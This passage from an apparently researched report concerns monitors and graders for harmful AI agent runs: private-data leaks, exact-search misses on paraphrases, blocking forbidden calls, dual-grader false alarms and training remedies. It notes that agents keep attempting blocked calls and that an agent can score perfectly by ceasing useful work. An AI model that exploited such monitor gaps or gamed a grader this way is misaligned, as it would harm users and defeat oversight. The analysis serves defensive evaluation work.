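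The main weakness of an exact text search is that it misses paraphrases. If the itinerary lists a flight that lands at 18:40 on Tuesday and the agent writes "she gets in on Tuesday evening", the search finds no match. The system could treat every message after the read as private, but then the record would work the same way as the order rule. A language model could compare the meaning of the two texts, but that would bring back grading errors.

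A record also covers only what its designer thought to include. A list of private data doesn't help detect the harm in the deleted contract, which requires a record of copies, or in the ten purchases, which require a running total. A free-form memory such as MAGE's has no fixed fields, but it caught only a third of the combinations in Hong and colleagues' test. They suggest that this is because the information to keep has to be selected before it is clear what will matter.

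Developers might prefer to use such a record to block calls while the agent is working, which can prevent the damage without changing what the agent tries to do. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models they tested, but the models attempted the calls just as often. Training could reduce the attempts only if the verdict counted towards the reward.

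#### Using two verdicts together

The results from Setia and colleagues support grading the run and the end state separately, then penalising a run if either grader reports harm. During training, though, most runs may be harmless. If 10 in every 1,000 runs cause harm, then at the rates measured on OS-Harm, the two graders would together flag about 8 of those 10 and about 173 of the 990 harmless runs.

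The alternative is to leave out the runs on which the graders disagree. On OS-Harm, this would have removed 24 of 147 runs, including 10 of the 15 false alarms. It would also have removed 14 of the 47 harms that at least one grader caught, and harm that appears only in combination may well be overrepresented among those 14. A person could review the disputed runs instead, which is closer to what Setia and colleagues recommend.

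#### Evidence from training

Setia and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all graded finished runs without training an agent on the verdicts. Setia and colleagues think signals like theirs could help build rewards, but they advise against running the state-checker continuously because it is expensive and its verdicts vary. They propose running it once over a set of tasks to find harms that the fixed checks miss, then adding cheap checks for those harms.

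Among the training experiments on tool calls, RUBAS comes closest to testing one of the remedies, because some of its items govern the order or number of calls. But its runs lasted at most four turns, it did not count combined harms separately, and when it removed the tool-use items, it also removed simple bans on single tools. CM2's prerequisites also depend on the order of calls, and DRACO's criteria can cover a whole run, but both experiments measured task success.

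Testing any of the four remedies in a training experiment would require tasks in which the agent has good reasons both to read the itinerary and to email the supplier. The experiment would have to count disclosures and also how often the agent still reads the itinerary and then sends the agenda. Counting disclosures alone would overrate the order rule, because an agent that had stopped emailing anyone would get a perfect score.
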